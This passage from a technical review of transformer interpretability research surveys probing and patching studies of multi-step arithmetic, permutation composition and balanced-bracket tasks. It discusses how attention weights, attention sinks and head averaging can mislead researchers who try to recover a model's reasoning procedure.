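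They also patched the fixed-order model. When they changed the numbers in a way that altered an intermediate result, the effects continued into later steps. When the new numbers gave the same result, as 18 − 7 would for m, the effects faded once that result was complete. This is good evidence that later steps use the result rather than the original numbers. In another test, they limited how far back each token could attend. Accuracy was zero when tokens could attend only to the current step, and recovered quickly once they could attend to the end of the previous one.

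Even this model had an easier task than it seems, because each premise uses the result just before it and so the model never has to look up which variable a letter refers to.

The shortcut doesn't fully describe the varied-order models either. The original model scored 73% to 83% on three-step problems with one subtracted variable, where just combining the numbers would almost always fail. A larger GPT-2 that started from pretrained weights scored 97% on five-step problems with three subtracted variables, but 5% with four. The larger model may track how often each number's sign reverses, which would be an alternative correct procedure if it worked every time.

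The model may also fail partly because it saw few such problems in training. Under the rules that generate the data, only about one in 256 five-step problems subtracts a variable in all four places. In a later experiment, using ten times as many five-step templates raised accuracy on these problems from 25% to 47%. Lin and colleagues still attribute the failure to the shortcut because accuracy remained low. Counting how many wrong answers match the shortcut's prediction, such as 21 in the example, would test this directly.

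They found a similar drop in GPT-4o, from nearly 100% to about 30% on three-step problems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Redwood Research has since measured much longer unwritten reasoning in models up to GPT-5.5, so the test would be worth repeating on newer models.

### When the answer forms

A model may already have computed some results before it writes out the steps. In that case, attention between the written steps doesn't reveal how the model first computed those results. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained probes at every token and layer on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?".

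In eight of the nine models listed, a probe could read B with more than 90% accuracy before the model began to write. For A, which takes two steps, the best accuracy before writing ranged from 40% to 73% across models, and it rose to at least 98% during the written reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B also computed a variable that the question didn't need, so a tree built from these probes would contain an extra node.

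Kudo and colleagues then patched this model by inserting hidden states from a problem with B = 2 + 3 while it worked on one with B = 2 + 4. The answer changed from 7 to 6, and the equivalent change occurred in all 2,000 test problems. But when they also forced the model to keep the original written steps, it always gave the original answer, so the early result affects the answer through what the model writes.

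The patch covered the position of the last number, so it could have carried the 3 as well as the sum. Lin and colleagues' control, which uses different numbers with the same result, would separate the two. Following the text can also be a shortcut. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found that small models mostly get the final answer from a written calculation by copying a number from a certain position.

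How early a model's answer is available depends on the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a probe to predict answers before any written reasoning. It was almost perfect on yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, but much worse on logic questions. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that the answers of two large reasoning models could be decoded early on general-knowledge questions, but emerged gradually on graduate-level science questions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each written step on school maths problems and asked for the answer, and the models got almost none right after the earliest steps.

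A probe may also detect the next word instead of a settled answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning. Their probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer scored 22.1%, close to chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate.

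This concern applies to only some of the results from Kudo and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value of A became decodable two equations before the model wrote it, so the probe wasn't just detecting the next word. In Mistral-Nemo and Llama 3.2, the probe's accuracy for A passed 90% only in the equation that states the answer.

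## Composing permutations: two procedures, the same answers

A task can have more than one correct procedure, though in most of the cases so far the alternative to the correct procedure was a shortcut. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow objects through a long series of rearrangements and found signs of two procedures. The order of the training data alone could determine which one a model learned.

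### Tracking three objects

Three objects in a row, A B C, can be rearranged in six ways, called permutations. One leaves the row unchanged, three swap the objects in two places, and two rotate the row by moving the last object to the front or the first to the end. Carrying out one permutation after another is called composing them.

A permutation's parity is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even otherwise. A single swap is odd, and a rotation is even because it takes two swaps.

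| Step | Move | Parity | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap places 1 and 2 | odd | B A C |
| 2 | swap places 2 and 3 | odd | B C A |
| 3 | swap places 1 and 2 | odd | C B A |
| 4 | move the last object to the front | even | A C B |

Three of the four moves are odd, so the result is odd. The order of the moves affects the final row but not its parity, so a model can find the parity just by counting odd moves.

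The table works from left to right. We can also combine the moves in pairs. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together swap places 1 and 3. Applying these two combined moves to A B C gives B C A and then A C B, the same answer. Here are the two trees:

```
Left to right

height 3                          A C B
                                 /     \
height 2                     C B A      \
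                            /     \      \
height 1                B C A      \      \
                       /     \      \      \
height 0          step 1  step 2  step 3  step 4

By pairs

height 2                       A C B
                          /             \
height 1     first to the end     swap places 1 and 3
                /      \               /      \
height 0    step 1    step 2       step 3    step 4
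```

Both trees are correct and have the same leaves and root. But "swap places 1 and 3" is a change to the row, not a row that exists after any of the four steps, so a researcher who looked only for intermediate rows would miss it.

The trees' heights differ much more for long sequences. With 100 moves, the left-to-right tree has a height of 99 and the pairwise tree a height of 7. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks for both procedures. A recurrent network composes $k$ moves in $k$ steps, and a multilayer network combines neighbouring pairs in about $\log k$ layers.

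### Four candidate procedures

Li and colleagues considered four procedures that a transformer might use:

- **Sequential:** each layer adds one move to the row computed so far.
- **Parallel:** the model finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.
- **Associative:** each layer combines neighbouring blocks of moves, so the blocks double in length.
- **Parity-associative:** early layers compute the parity of the result, and later layers combine blocks to find out which row of that parity is the answer.

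The parallel procedure relies on the fact that every permutation of three objects is a rotation, possibly followed by a swap of places 2 and 3. In the example, steps 1 and 3 are each a forward rotation (first object to the end) followed by this swap. Step 2 is the swap alone, and step 4 is a backward rotation. A rotation that comes after an odd number of swaps counts in the opposite direction, so step 4 counts as forward. The three forward rotations cancel out and the three swaps amount to one, which turns A B C into A C B. A transformer can do this kind of counting in a constant number of layers, but no one knows a similar method for five objects.

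Li and colleagues distinguished the procedures with prefix patching. They ran the model on two inputs that differ only in the first move, then copied the residual stream at all of the first $t$ positions, after a certain layer, from one run into the other. If the patch restores the answer from the run it was copied from, those positions still held the information about the first move that the model would have used.

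Suppose the sequential model composes one move per layer in the four-step example. After two layers, it has reached C B A at the third position, so patching the first three positions changes its answer. The associative model already has its answer at the fourth position, so the same patch has no effect.

The table gives the predictions for idealized models. The patching column lists how many positions the researcher has to patch at the input and after layers 1, 2 and 3 for a sequence of eight moves. The probe columns are for longer sequences.

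| Procedure | Positions to patch | Rows a probe can read after layer $l$ | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | about $l$ | improves along with the row probe, or stays flat |
| Parallel | 1 until the calculation is done, then all 8 | all, after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | about $2^l$ | improves along with the row probe, or stays flat |
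| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 if both answers have the same parity; otherwise all 8 once parity is computed | about $2^l$ | perfect after a few layers |

When the two answers differ in parity, patching fewer positions in a parity-associative model should restore part of the answer. The model then favours a row with the wrong parity.

### What the models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 moves for three objects and another million for five objects, which have 120 permutations. They used 90% of the sequences for training and the rest for analysis. The models had to give the current row after every move. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, an open 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

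The patching results fell into two groups, one matching the associative procedure and the other the parity-associative one. Probing split the models the same way. In both groups, the row probe's accuracy grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, parity became decodable in early layers, well before the row. In some associative models, a linear probe could not decode parity at any layer, even though the final answer determines parity.

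Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel procedure. The sequential one could not have worked on long inputs, because a 12-layer model that composes one move per layer can't compose 100 of them. Finding no evidence of the parallel procedure for three objects is more informative, since a transformer could in principle have used it.

The two types gave equally good answers on short sequences, but associative models generally did better on long ones. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 moves, then on 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect on 25 moves, but only the two that turned out to be associative could already handle 50. When a parity-associative model started getting the row wrong, it usually still got the parity right on somewhat longer sequences, whereas associative models started getting both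 wrong at the same length.

The weakness may come from how parity-associative models combine blocks. For three objects, the models' hidden states form a triangular prism. One direction separates odd rows from even ones, and the other two separate the rows into three pairs, each with one odd and one even row. A result in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) implies that the pairs for two blocks don't determine the pair for their combination. The model must also use parity at each merge, which adds a possible source of error.

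### How often each procedure appears

GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative procedures, whether or not they had first been trained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative procedure if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Training a model to predict parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative procedure, even if it was a pretrained Pythia that would otherwise have learned the associative one.

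These proportions depend on an early classification. Li and colleagues sorted the models after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing results. They compared how far along the sequence each model could predict the parity and the row.

Zhang and Li repeated the three-object experiment with Pythia-160M, using new sequences throughout training. Of three models trained from random weights, one learned parity first and two looked associative. A pretrained model also looked associative. In a separate set of eight models trained from random weights, seven learned parity first. So the tendency that Li and colleagues reported for Pythia seems real, but it is easy to miss in a few runs.

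Some models never get beyond parity. Zhang and Li trained smaller, four-layer models on three objects. After the first 16 moves, these models got the parity right 99.9% of the time but the row only 33.3% of the time, as expected from guessing among the three rows with the right parity. With four objects, knowing the parity leaves 12 possible rows, and one model narrowed these to four. When the right row was among the four, the model picked it 25% of the time. The list of candidates should therefore also include procedures that solve only part of the task.

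The wording of the task may also affect which procedure a model uses. The published version of Li and colleagues' paper tests models on instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." In this test, the pretrained Pythia looked parity-associative and the Pythia trained from random weights looked associative, the reverse of the usual pattern. This could be chance, since there was only one model of each kind, but it is a reason not to assume that a model uses the same procedure in every format.

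### Parity heads and tree-like attention

Attention maps offer a further way to tell the types apart. In the early layers of parity-associative models, Li and colleagues found parity heads, which attend mainly to odd moves. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones:

| Objects | Two highest scores, parity-associative model | Highest score, associative model |
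|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% and 86% | 3% |
| 5 | 84% and 81% | 6% |

The difference is large and fits the probing results, but the maps show only which moves the heads read. The model must also compute whether the number of those moves is odd, and the maps don't show that computation. Li and colleagues did not ablate these heads, so we don't know how much the answers depend on them.

In associative models, attention becomes sparser in later layers and forms a tree-like pattern. To draw the tree, Li and colleagues took the largest attention weight from any head for each pair of positions and kept it only if it exceeded 0.95 and was among the strongest for both positions. They then traced the remaining links back from the last position. The links span wider gaps in successive layers, as expected if the blocks are growing.

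The drawings also contain redundant and crossing links. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, which makes sense because the model must give the row after every move. In the four-step example, the third position needs the product of steps 1 to 3, which isn't a node in the pairwise tree for the full sequence.

The tree pattern is weaker evidence than the parity heads. It comes from three example inputs, and the filtering would make many attention maps look more like trees. A parity-associative model also combines blocks, so it should produce a similar pattern, but Li and colleagues don't show a drawing of one. The threshold would also miss a link like the one in Saparov and colleagues' model, where the information came from the position with the smallest weight. And researchers have proved that attention can be uninformative even in a model that solves its task.

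### What the signatures leave open

Li and colleagues warn that their signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a model to be using a given procedure. Lacking the associative signature rules out the idealized associative procedure, but a model that shows the signature may still be doing something else.

For example, a model could collect the moves in blocks of doubling length without composing them, then work out the result at the end. Patching would give the same pattern, because it measures how far information about the first move has travelled, not what the model has done with it. The probe results make this less likely, since rows become decodable layer by layer. But Li and colleagues trained probes only for the row and its parity, both computed from the start of the sequence. They did not look for combined moves in the middle, such as "swap places 1 and 3" for steps 3 and 4.

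A researcher could look for that node directly. Six pairs of moves combine to swap places 1 and 3. A linear probe trained to recognize this swap from some of the pairs should also recognize it from the others if the model composes steps 3 and 4, but should fail on them if the model only stores the two moves side by side. Patching the combined move to a different one would then test whether the answer depends on it.

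### Scoring a tree against its rivals

A recovered tree can match one procedure fairly well even when the model uses another. Suppose a researcher perfectly recovers the pairwise tree for four moves but scores it against the left-to-right tree. Each tree has three conclusions, counting the root, and they share two: the product of the first two moves and the final answer. The F1 score is therefore 0.67, which looks like partial recovery of a procedure the model didn't use.

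A score for selecting the right leaves would not distinguish the two procedures, because every move belongs to both trees. The trees are easier to tell apart on longer inputs. With 64 moves, each tree has 63 conclusions and the two share only six, so the same comparison gives an F1 score of 0.10.

Researchers should therefore score the recovered tree against every plausible procedure, on inputs where the procedures' trees differ most. The same applies to logic puzzles, where one conclusion can have several valid proofs. Researchers also need to repeat the comparison for each trained model. Gatmiry and colleagues found that random starting weights can determine which of two sorting procedures a model learns, and for permutations the order of the training data alone can determine the procedure. Averaging over several models could produce a tree that none of them uses.

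## Balanced brackets: correct models whose attention shows no stack

A transformer can track nested brackets correctly while giving every earlier token the same attention weight. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves this and reports that ordinary training often produces attention maps that look nothing like the textbook stack procedure. This is the clearest counterexample to reading a procedure from attention, because the textbook procedure for brackets implies precisely where each token should attend.

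### Brackets and the stack

A Dyck language consists of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest properly. `[()]` qualifies but `([)]` does not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The bounded-depth language $\text{Dyck}_{k,D}$ has $k$ types of bracket and a maximum depth of $D$.

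The textbook parser keeps a stack, a list that changes only at the top. It puts each opening bracket on top and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so only the top bracket can be closed next.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `]` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack afterwards | `(` | `( [` | `(` | `( [` | `(` | empty |
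| Attends to position | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | start token |

The last row follows the rule in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) that each token attends to whatever is on top of the stack after the parser has processed that token. The token at position 5 should therefore attend to position 1, skipping the three brackets in between. The next token can be any opening bracket or `)`, but not `]`.

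Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that two layers are enough for this. The first layer attends to all earlier tokens to compute the depth, and the second uses the depth to find the last unclosed bracket. They also constructed a network with $D+1$ layers that cancels the innermost pairs first and works outwards, so the stack isn't the only correct procedure.

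Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced the stack pattern, which they found in two-layer transformers with four heads. When every string began with a start token, at least one head matched the stack on all strings of the training length. Without a start token, the heads of a model for two bracket types almost never matched the stack, yet the model was nearly perfect on strings of 40 to 50 tokens. On strings of 76 to 100 tokens, it got only 15% right, while the model with the start token got 93% right.

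### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues asked what attention has to look like in a model that predicts brackets optimally at every length. They considered two-layer transformers with a minimal first layer, whose output at each bracket depends only on that bracket's type and depth.

Let $o$ be the first layer's output for an opening bracket and $c$ its output for the matching closing bracket. Let $y$ and $y'$ be its outputs for any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. The balance condition is

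$$(o - c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(y - y') = 0$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices that produce the second layer's keys and queries.

For a given type and depth of pair, the ratio of the attention weight on an opening bracket to the weight on its matching closing bracket must be the same whichever closing bracket attends to the pair. If the ratio is 3, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 satisfy the condition, and so do 0.03 and 0.01. The condition doesn't require any weight to be large, and it doesn't involve the top of the stack.

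### Why matched pairs have to cancel

A matched pair should not affect later predictions. The same tokens can follow `([]` and `([][]`, however many more pairs we insert.

Suppose that an unclosed `(` contributes (0, 1) to the attention output and an unclosed `[` contributes (0, −1), while each matched pair leaves a small remainder of (0.1, 0). In the architecture that Wen and colleagues analyse, a normalisation step then rescales the output to length 1:

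| Inserted pairs | Output if `(` is open | Output if `[` is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 10 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.01) | (1.00, −0.01) |

The two cases need different closing brackets, but their outputs become almost identical as the number of pairs grows. So a model that is correct at every length must have a remainder of exactly zero.

For the two contributions to cancel, the partners' value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the attention weights must offset any difference in the vectors' lengths. Those lengths don't depend on which bracket is attending, so the ratio of the weights can't depend on it either, a requirement called the balance condition.

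The proof assumes that the model minimises a squared loss at every string length, that no value vector becomes zero when normalisation subtracts its mean, and that normalisation always rescales fully. Conversely, Wen and colleagues show that balanced attention is enough if the first layer's outputs are sufficiently distinct and the rest of the second layer is suitably built. In the standard GPT arrangement, which adds the residual stream before normalising, correct models still need a similar balance, but balance no longer guarantees that a perfect model exists.

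### How uniform attention solves the task

If $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are zero, every attention score is zero and the balance condition holds automatically. Each position then attends equally to itself and everything before it. Wen and colleagues construct a correct model of this kind, which works as follows on `([][]`:

1. The first layer counts +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The total is 1, and averaging over six tokens, including the start token, gives 1/6. The start token contributes another 1/6 in a separate entry. Dividing the first number by the second gives the depth, 1.
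2. The second layer has a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds to its direction and its partner subtracts from it. The square brackets give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so only the `(` remains.
3. Normalisation restores the remaining vector to length 1. The feed-forward block looks up the unclosed bracket at the current depth, finds `(`, and allows `)` but not `]`.

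The start token is necessary because `(` and `((` would otherwise produce the same averages. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these exceeded 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed-attention model could similarly learn more complicated grammars.

The attention map of such a model contains no information about the brackets, but the model still represents the stack. After the matched pairs cancel, the sum in step 2 consists of the unclosed brackets, each marked with its depth. A probe on the attention output could therefore recover the stack, while any method that builds a tree from the attention weights would fail.

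### Bounded lengths and single weight matrices

Real models train on strings of limited length and never reach the exact optimum. For this case, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version. Let $S$ be the remainder that one matched pair leaves, and $P$ the size of the attention output on a short reference string. For strings of length $N$,

$$\|S\| \le \frac{C}{N}\,P$$

where $C$ depends on the maximum depth, the model's error and how sharply the feed-forward block can respond to small changes. A long string has room for about $N/2$ pairs, and their combined remainders must not drown out the bracket that is still open. Many attention patterns without a stack satisfy this bound too.

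The theorem applies only when the loss is extremely small, because it guarantees good predictions on even the rarest string. With two bracket types and an even chance of opening or closing, the loss must be below a small constant times $16^{-N}$. For a maximum depth of 4, the smallest $N$ the theorem covers is 33, where $16^{-N}$ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The theorem explains why long strings favour balance, but it therefore doesn't directly apply to the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

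Another theorem applies to any transformer with $L$ layers and weight matrices of limited size. With high probability, a somewhat wider transformer with $4L$ layers and random weights can be made to closely approximate it by setting some of the random weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged.

The construction uses $2L$ layers to imitate the original, while the other $2L$ pass their input on unchanged. These idle layers can be anywhere, so any weight matrix can belong to one of them. Two transformers that do entirely different things can therefore share that matrix, and nobody could tell them apart by inspecting it alone.

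This proof concerns what pruning could produce, and ordinary training may not produce such networks. But *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) gives a similar example in practice, where a random transformer learned to balance parentheses when only its input and output embeddings were trained. Its attention matrices stayed random, so nobody could tell from them alone which task it had learned.

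### What training produces

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of two bracket types, nested at most 4 deep and fewer than 28 tokens long. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Their second-layer attention varied with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the position encoding, and most of the attention maps did not look like a stack.

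The researchers measured the variation between two maps by adding up the squared differences between corresponding entries. If one model puts all of a row's weight on position 1 and another puts it all on position 2, that row contributes 2. On a string of 16 brackets, the average over 40 random starts was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random attention maps. With a minimal first layer and one particular encoding of type and depth, the variation fell to 0.24, so training produced similar patterns even though the theorem allows many in this setting.

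These models had not fully learned the task. On strings of 400 to 500 tokens, their accuracy fell well short of perfect, and models with larger remainders from matched pairs tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for any change in the predictions for a string when nested matched pairs are placed in front of it. This reduced the remainders and improved accuracy on long strings.

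The improvement fits the theory, but the penalty directly trains the model to ignore matched pairs, which it must do to handle long strings. In a second experiment, on strings that could end with brackets still open, smaller remainders were not associated with better accuracy under standard training, although the penalty still helped.

The proof about uniform attention shows that a model can be correct without its attention showing a stack, since the model in the proof is right at every length. The experiments are less conclusive. A model can be accurate on familiar strings for the wrong reason, so the trained models may lack a stack because they haven't learned the correct procedure. *Patterning* (2026) discusses transformers that learned to classify strings of one bracket type from data in which counting brackets and checking their nesting always gave the same answer. Some learned to count,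 so they would accept `))((`, and others learned to check the nesting.

### Models that do show a stack

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found the stack pattern again in two-layer, one-head models trained on 20 bracket types with a maximum depth of 10. In models with 64-dimensional residual streams, the second layer gave 98% to 99.7% of its attention to the bracket on top of the stack. In harder versions of the task, blocking this attention link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. In one model trained from different starting weights, the first layer played the same role.

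The number of bracket types may partly explain the difference. The uniform model needs a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. The main task of Wen and colleagues requires 8 directions, and their models had 50 dimensions. The task of Sharma and colleagues requires 200, but their models had at most 64 dimensions. A model that attends to a single bracket doesn't need these separate directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models of Ebrahimi and colleagues had 256 dimensions and at most four bracket types, and their attention still showed a stack. Sharma and colleagues also compared 20 and 40 types at a maximum depth of 18, but this doesn't test the explanation, because the uniform model would need far more than 64 directions in both cases. Attention to the top of the stack hardly changed (98.6% and 98.3%).

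### Readable patterns can mislead too

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues consider the opposite mistake, trusting an attention map because it looks meaningful. They trained transformers to copy a string of brackets unchanged. This task requires neither parsing nor attention, because the residual connection already carries each token to its own output. Yet in a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, attention went almost entirely to closing brackets, a pattern that suggests parsing.

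The paper also gives an extreme case in which the final output matrix is zero, so the model outputs zero for every input, whatever its attention maps look like.

Whether readable heads matter more than others depends on how one measures importance. Kovaleva and others, cited by Wen and colleagues, disabled one head at a time and found that the most important heads were usually not readable. Voita and others pruned heads while retraining the rest, and most of the heads that survived had recognisable functions, though retraining may have changed what those heads do.

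Even a real stack pattern can mislead readers about how a model will behave. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models whose second layer attended to the last unclosed bracket. They then replaced each row of the attention map with a single link to the position with the largest weight, which is the natural way to read such a map. The simplified model matched the original well on familiar nesting depths. On deeper strings, where the original was about 75% accurate, the simplified model did slightly better, so someone who read the map as a clean stack would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

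### Analysing the whole circuit

Wen and colleagues criticize "myopic" methods, which examine one attention map or weight matrix in isolation. They say their criticism does not contradict work that traces circuits, the sets of interacting parts within a particular model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly argues that researchers need circuits because describing a model's internal features one by one leaves out how they combine.

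For small models, researchers can produce such accounts. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts a program from a one-layer transformer trained on one type of bracket nested at most 2 deep. The program specifies what the head averages, how the feed-forward block transforms the average and how the results affect the next token, and its predictions matched all of the model's. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, chooses the correct closing quotation mark. Attention is one step in that circuit, and the account also covers what the head copies.

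*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found a messier mechanism in larger language models, with up to 7 billion parameters. Many heads and neurons make their own predictions about closing brackets. Some are reliable and others promote wrong tokens, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable ones dominate. A researcher could therefore find a head that works perfectly in a model that still gets the answer wrong.

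A complete circuit may not be the only explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every candidate explanation for very small networks trained on logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the same causal tests.

Interventions can still distinguish between hypotheses about how a model handles brackets. On `([][]`, a researcher could block the last position's attention to the first `[` in the second layer. This would not affect a model that attends only to the top of the stack. In the uniform model, nothing would cancel the matching `]`, so the attention output would change direction. Blocking attention to both brackets would restore the original direction, which would be good evidence that the model relies on matched pairs cancelling.

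## How far an attention weight is evidence of computation

Since a correct model can attend to every earlier token equally, a missing pattern is weak evidence against a procedure. A link that does appear is harder to judge. In the puzzle about Erin, suppose a head at the end of the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough" gives a weight of 0.6 to the last word of "Erin is cold". It is tempting to conclude that the model has just used this fact to work out that Erin is rough. That conclusion needs five premises:

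1. The head copies a lot from a position with a large weight.
2. That position still holds the statement written there.
3. The weight comes from a single head, or from an average that represents the heads fairly.
4. The answer depends on what the head copied.
5. The model combines the copied fact with the rule to derive the conclusion.

Any of them can be false even though the weight really is 0.6.

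### How much a head copies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the same vector after the head has applied its value and output matrices. They measure each position's contribution by the length of $a_{i,j} f(x_j)$. If a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two positions whose transformed vectors have lengths 0.5 and 6, the contributions are 0.4 and 1.2. The position with the smaller weight contributes three times as much.

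In BERT's most variable head, vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.07 on the longest vector would contribute about as much as 0.93 on the shortest. Such extremes are unusual. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was only 22% of their mean. The worst mismatches involved the separator token that BERT's input has after each paragraph, which received large weights but had short vectors. Its rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for tokens other than punctuation and special markers. So for ordinary words, the weight is a reasonable rough guide to how much a token contributes.

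Very common words are a partial exception. BERT gave them shorter vectors without giving them lower weights, so words like "is" and "if" in a logic puzzle probably contribute less to the computation than an attention map suggests.

Correcting attention weights for vector length improves the structures that researchers recover. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues linked each English word to the German word with the largest weight. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8%, and it fell to 25.0% when they used the length of the weighted vector instead. The lengths come from the same forward pass as the weights, so a probe like MechanisticProbe could use them with little extra computation.

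Even a long vector may have no effect. Another vector can cancel it, as happens with matched brackets in Wen and colleagues' uniform model, or later layers may be insensitive to its direction.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their weight on a token from which they copy almost nothing. In decoder-only models this is usually the first token, and researchers call it an attention sink. The usual explanation is that the weights have to add up to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant.

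*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. It also describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

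Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks stop deep models from mixing their tokens too thoroughly. They found that changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected other positions much more without the start-of-text token.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. Sinks received 60% of the attention overall and 84% in one early layer. The paper counts sinks broadly, including newlines, the first 64 positions and any token that took more than 5% of the attention in a passage, so some of these tokens may have supplied useful information. But in the layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off, so most of that weight was probably keeping the heads' output small.

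Attention sinks can mislead anyone who deletes the first token and rescales the other weights before recovering a tree. Suppose a head gives 0.97 to the first token, 0.02 to "Erin is cold" and 0.01 to "Erin is big". After rescaling, the two facts get 0.67 and 0.33, and an idle head appears to have selected the correct fact. Keeping the original weights on the facts avoids this mistake.

Removing the special start token doesn't eliminate attention sinks. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models without such a token also form sinks at the first position, so if a puzzle opens with "Erin is cold", that fact may attract attention only because it comes first. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that removing the token can also badly degrade models trained to rely on it.

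The share of a head's attention on the sink indicates how active the head is, and it can change from row to row. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traced the heads that a model uses for a modified addition task and found that many of them attend to the first token, mostly at positions that don't matter for the task. Averaging such a head's attention over all rows would make the head look idle.

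### What a position holds

Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout because positions in higher layers hold a mixture of several words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each hidden state in BERT came from the word at that position. The median was 31% after one layer, 14% after six and 11% after twelve. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own word in 30% of cases.

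The same study contains the best reply to this objection. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to input vectors and used it to identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer, choosing among the tokens of the same input. So the hidden state at a position is usually still enough to identify its word, even though most of its content comes from elsewhere.

In a reasoning task, though, the head may attend to a position because of the added content. In LLaMA, for example, attention to the end of the rule could retrieve the conclusion "Erin is rough" rather than the rule itself.

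The causal mask makes it possible to test whether an attention link to a rule's last token carries a conclusion already derived there. If the prompt gives the rule before the fact, that token can't attend to the fact, so it can't hold the conclusion. If the same link still appears in that order, it must carry something else.

### Averaging over heads

Averaging can hide a specialist head, as it may have done in the studies of GPT-2 and LLaMA. It can also create a link that no head favours:

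| | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A method that follows the strongest link would choose statement B, although neither head attends to it most.

Heads can also have opposite effects, as in one of the list-sorting models. If one head adds (1, 0) to the stream and another adds (−1, 0), the average weight may be high while the combined contribution is zero. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the heads' weighted vectors before measuring the length of the sum.

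Combining heads works well when they do similar jobs. Limisiewicz and colleagues recovered better parse trees by averaging a few chosen heads. In the translation experiment, the vector sum over the best layer had an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 35.5% for the single head that contributed most. That head did about as well as the whole layer in four training runs but failed in the fifth.

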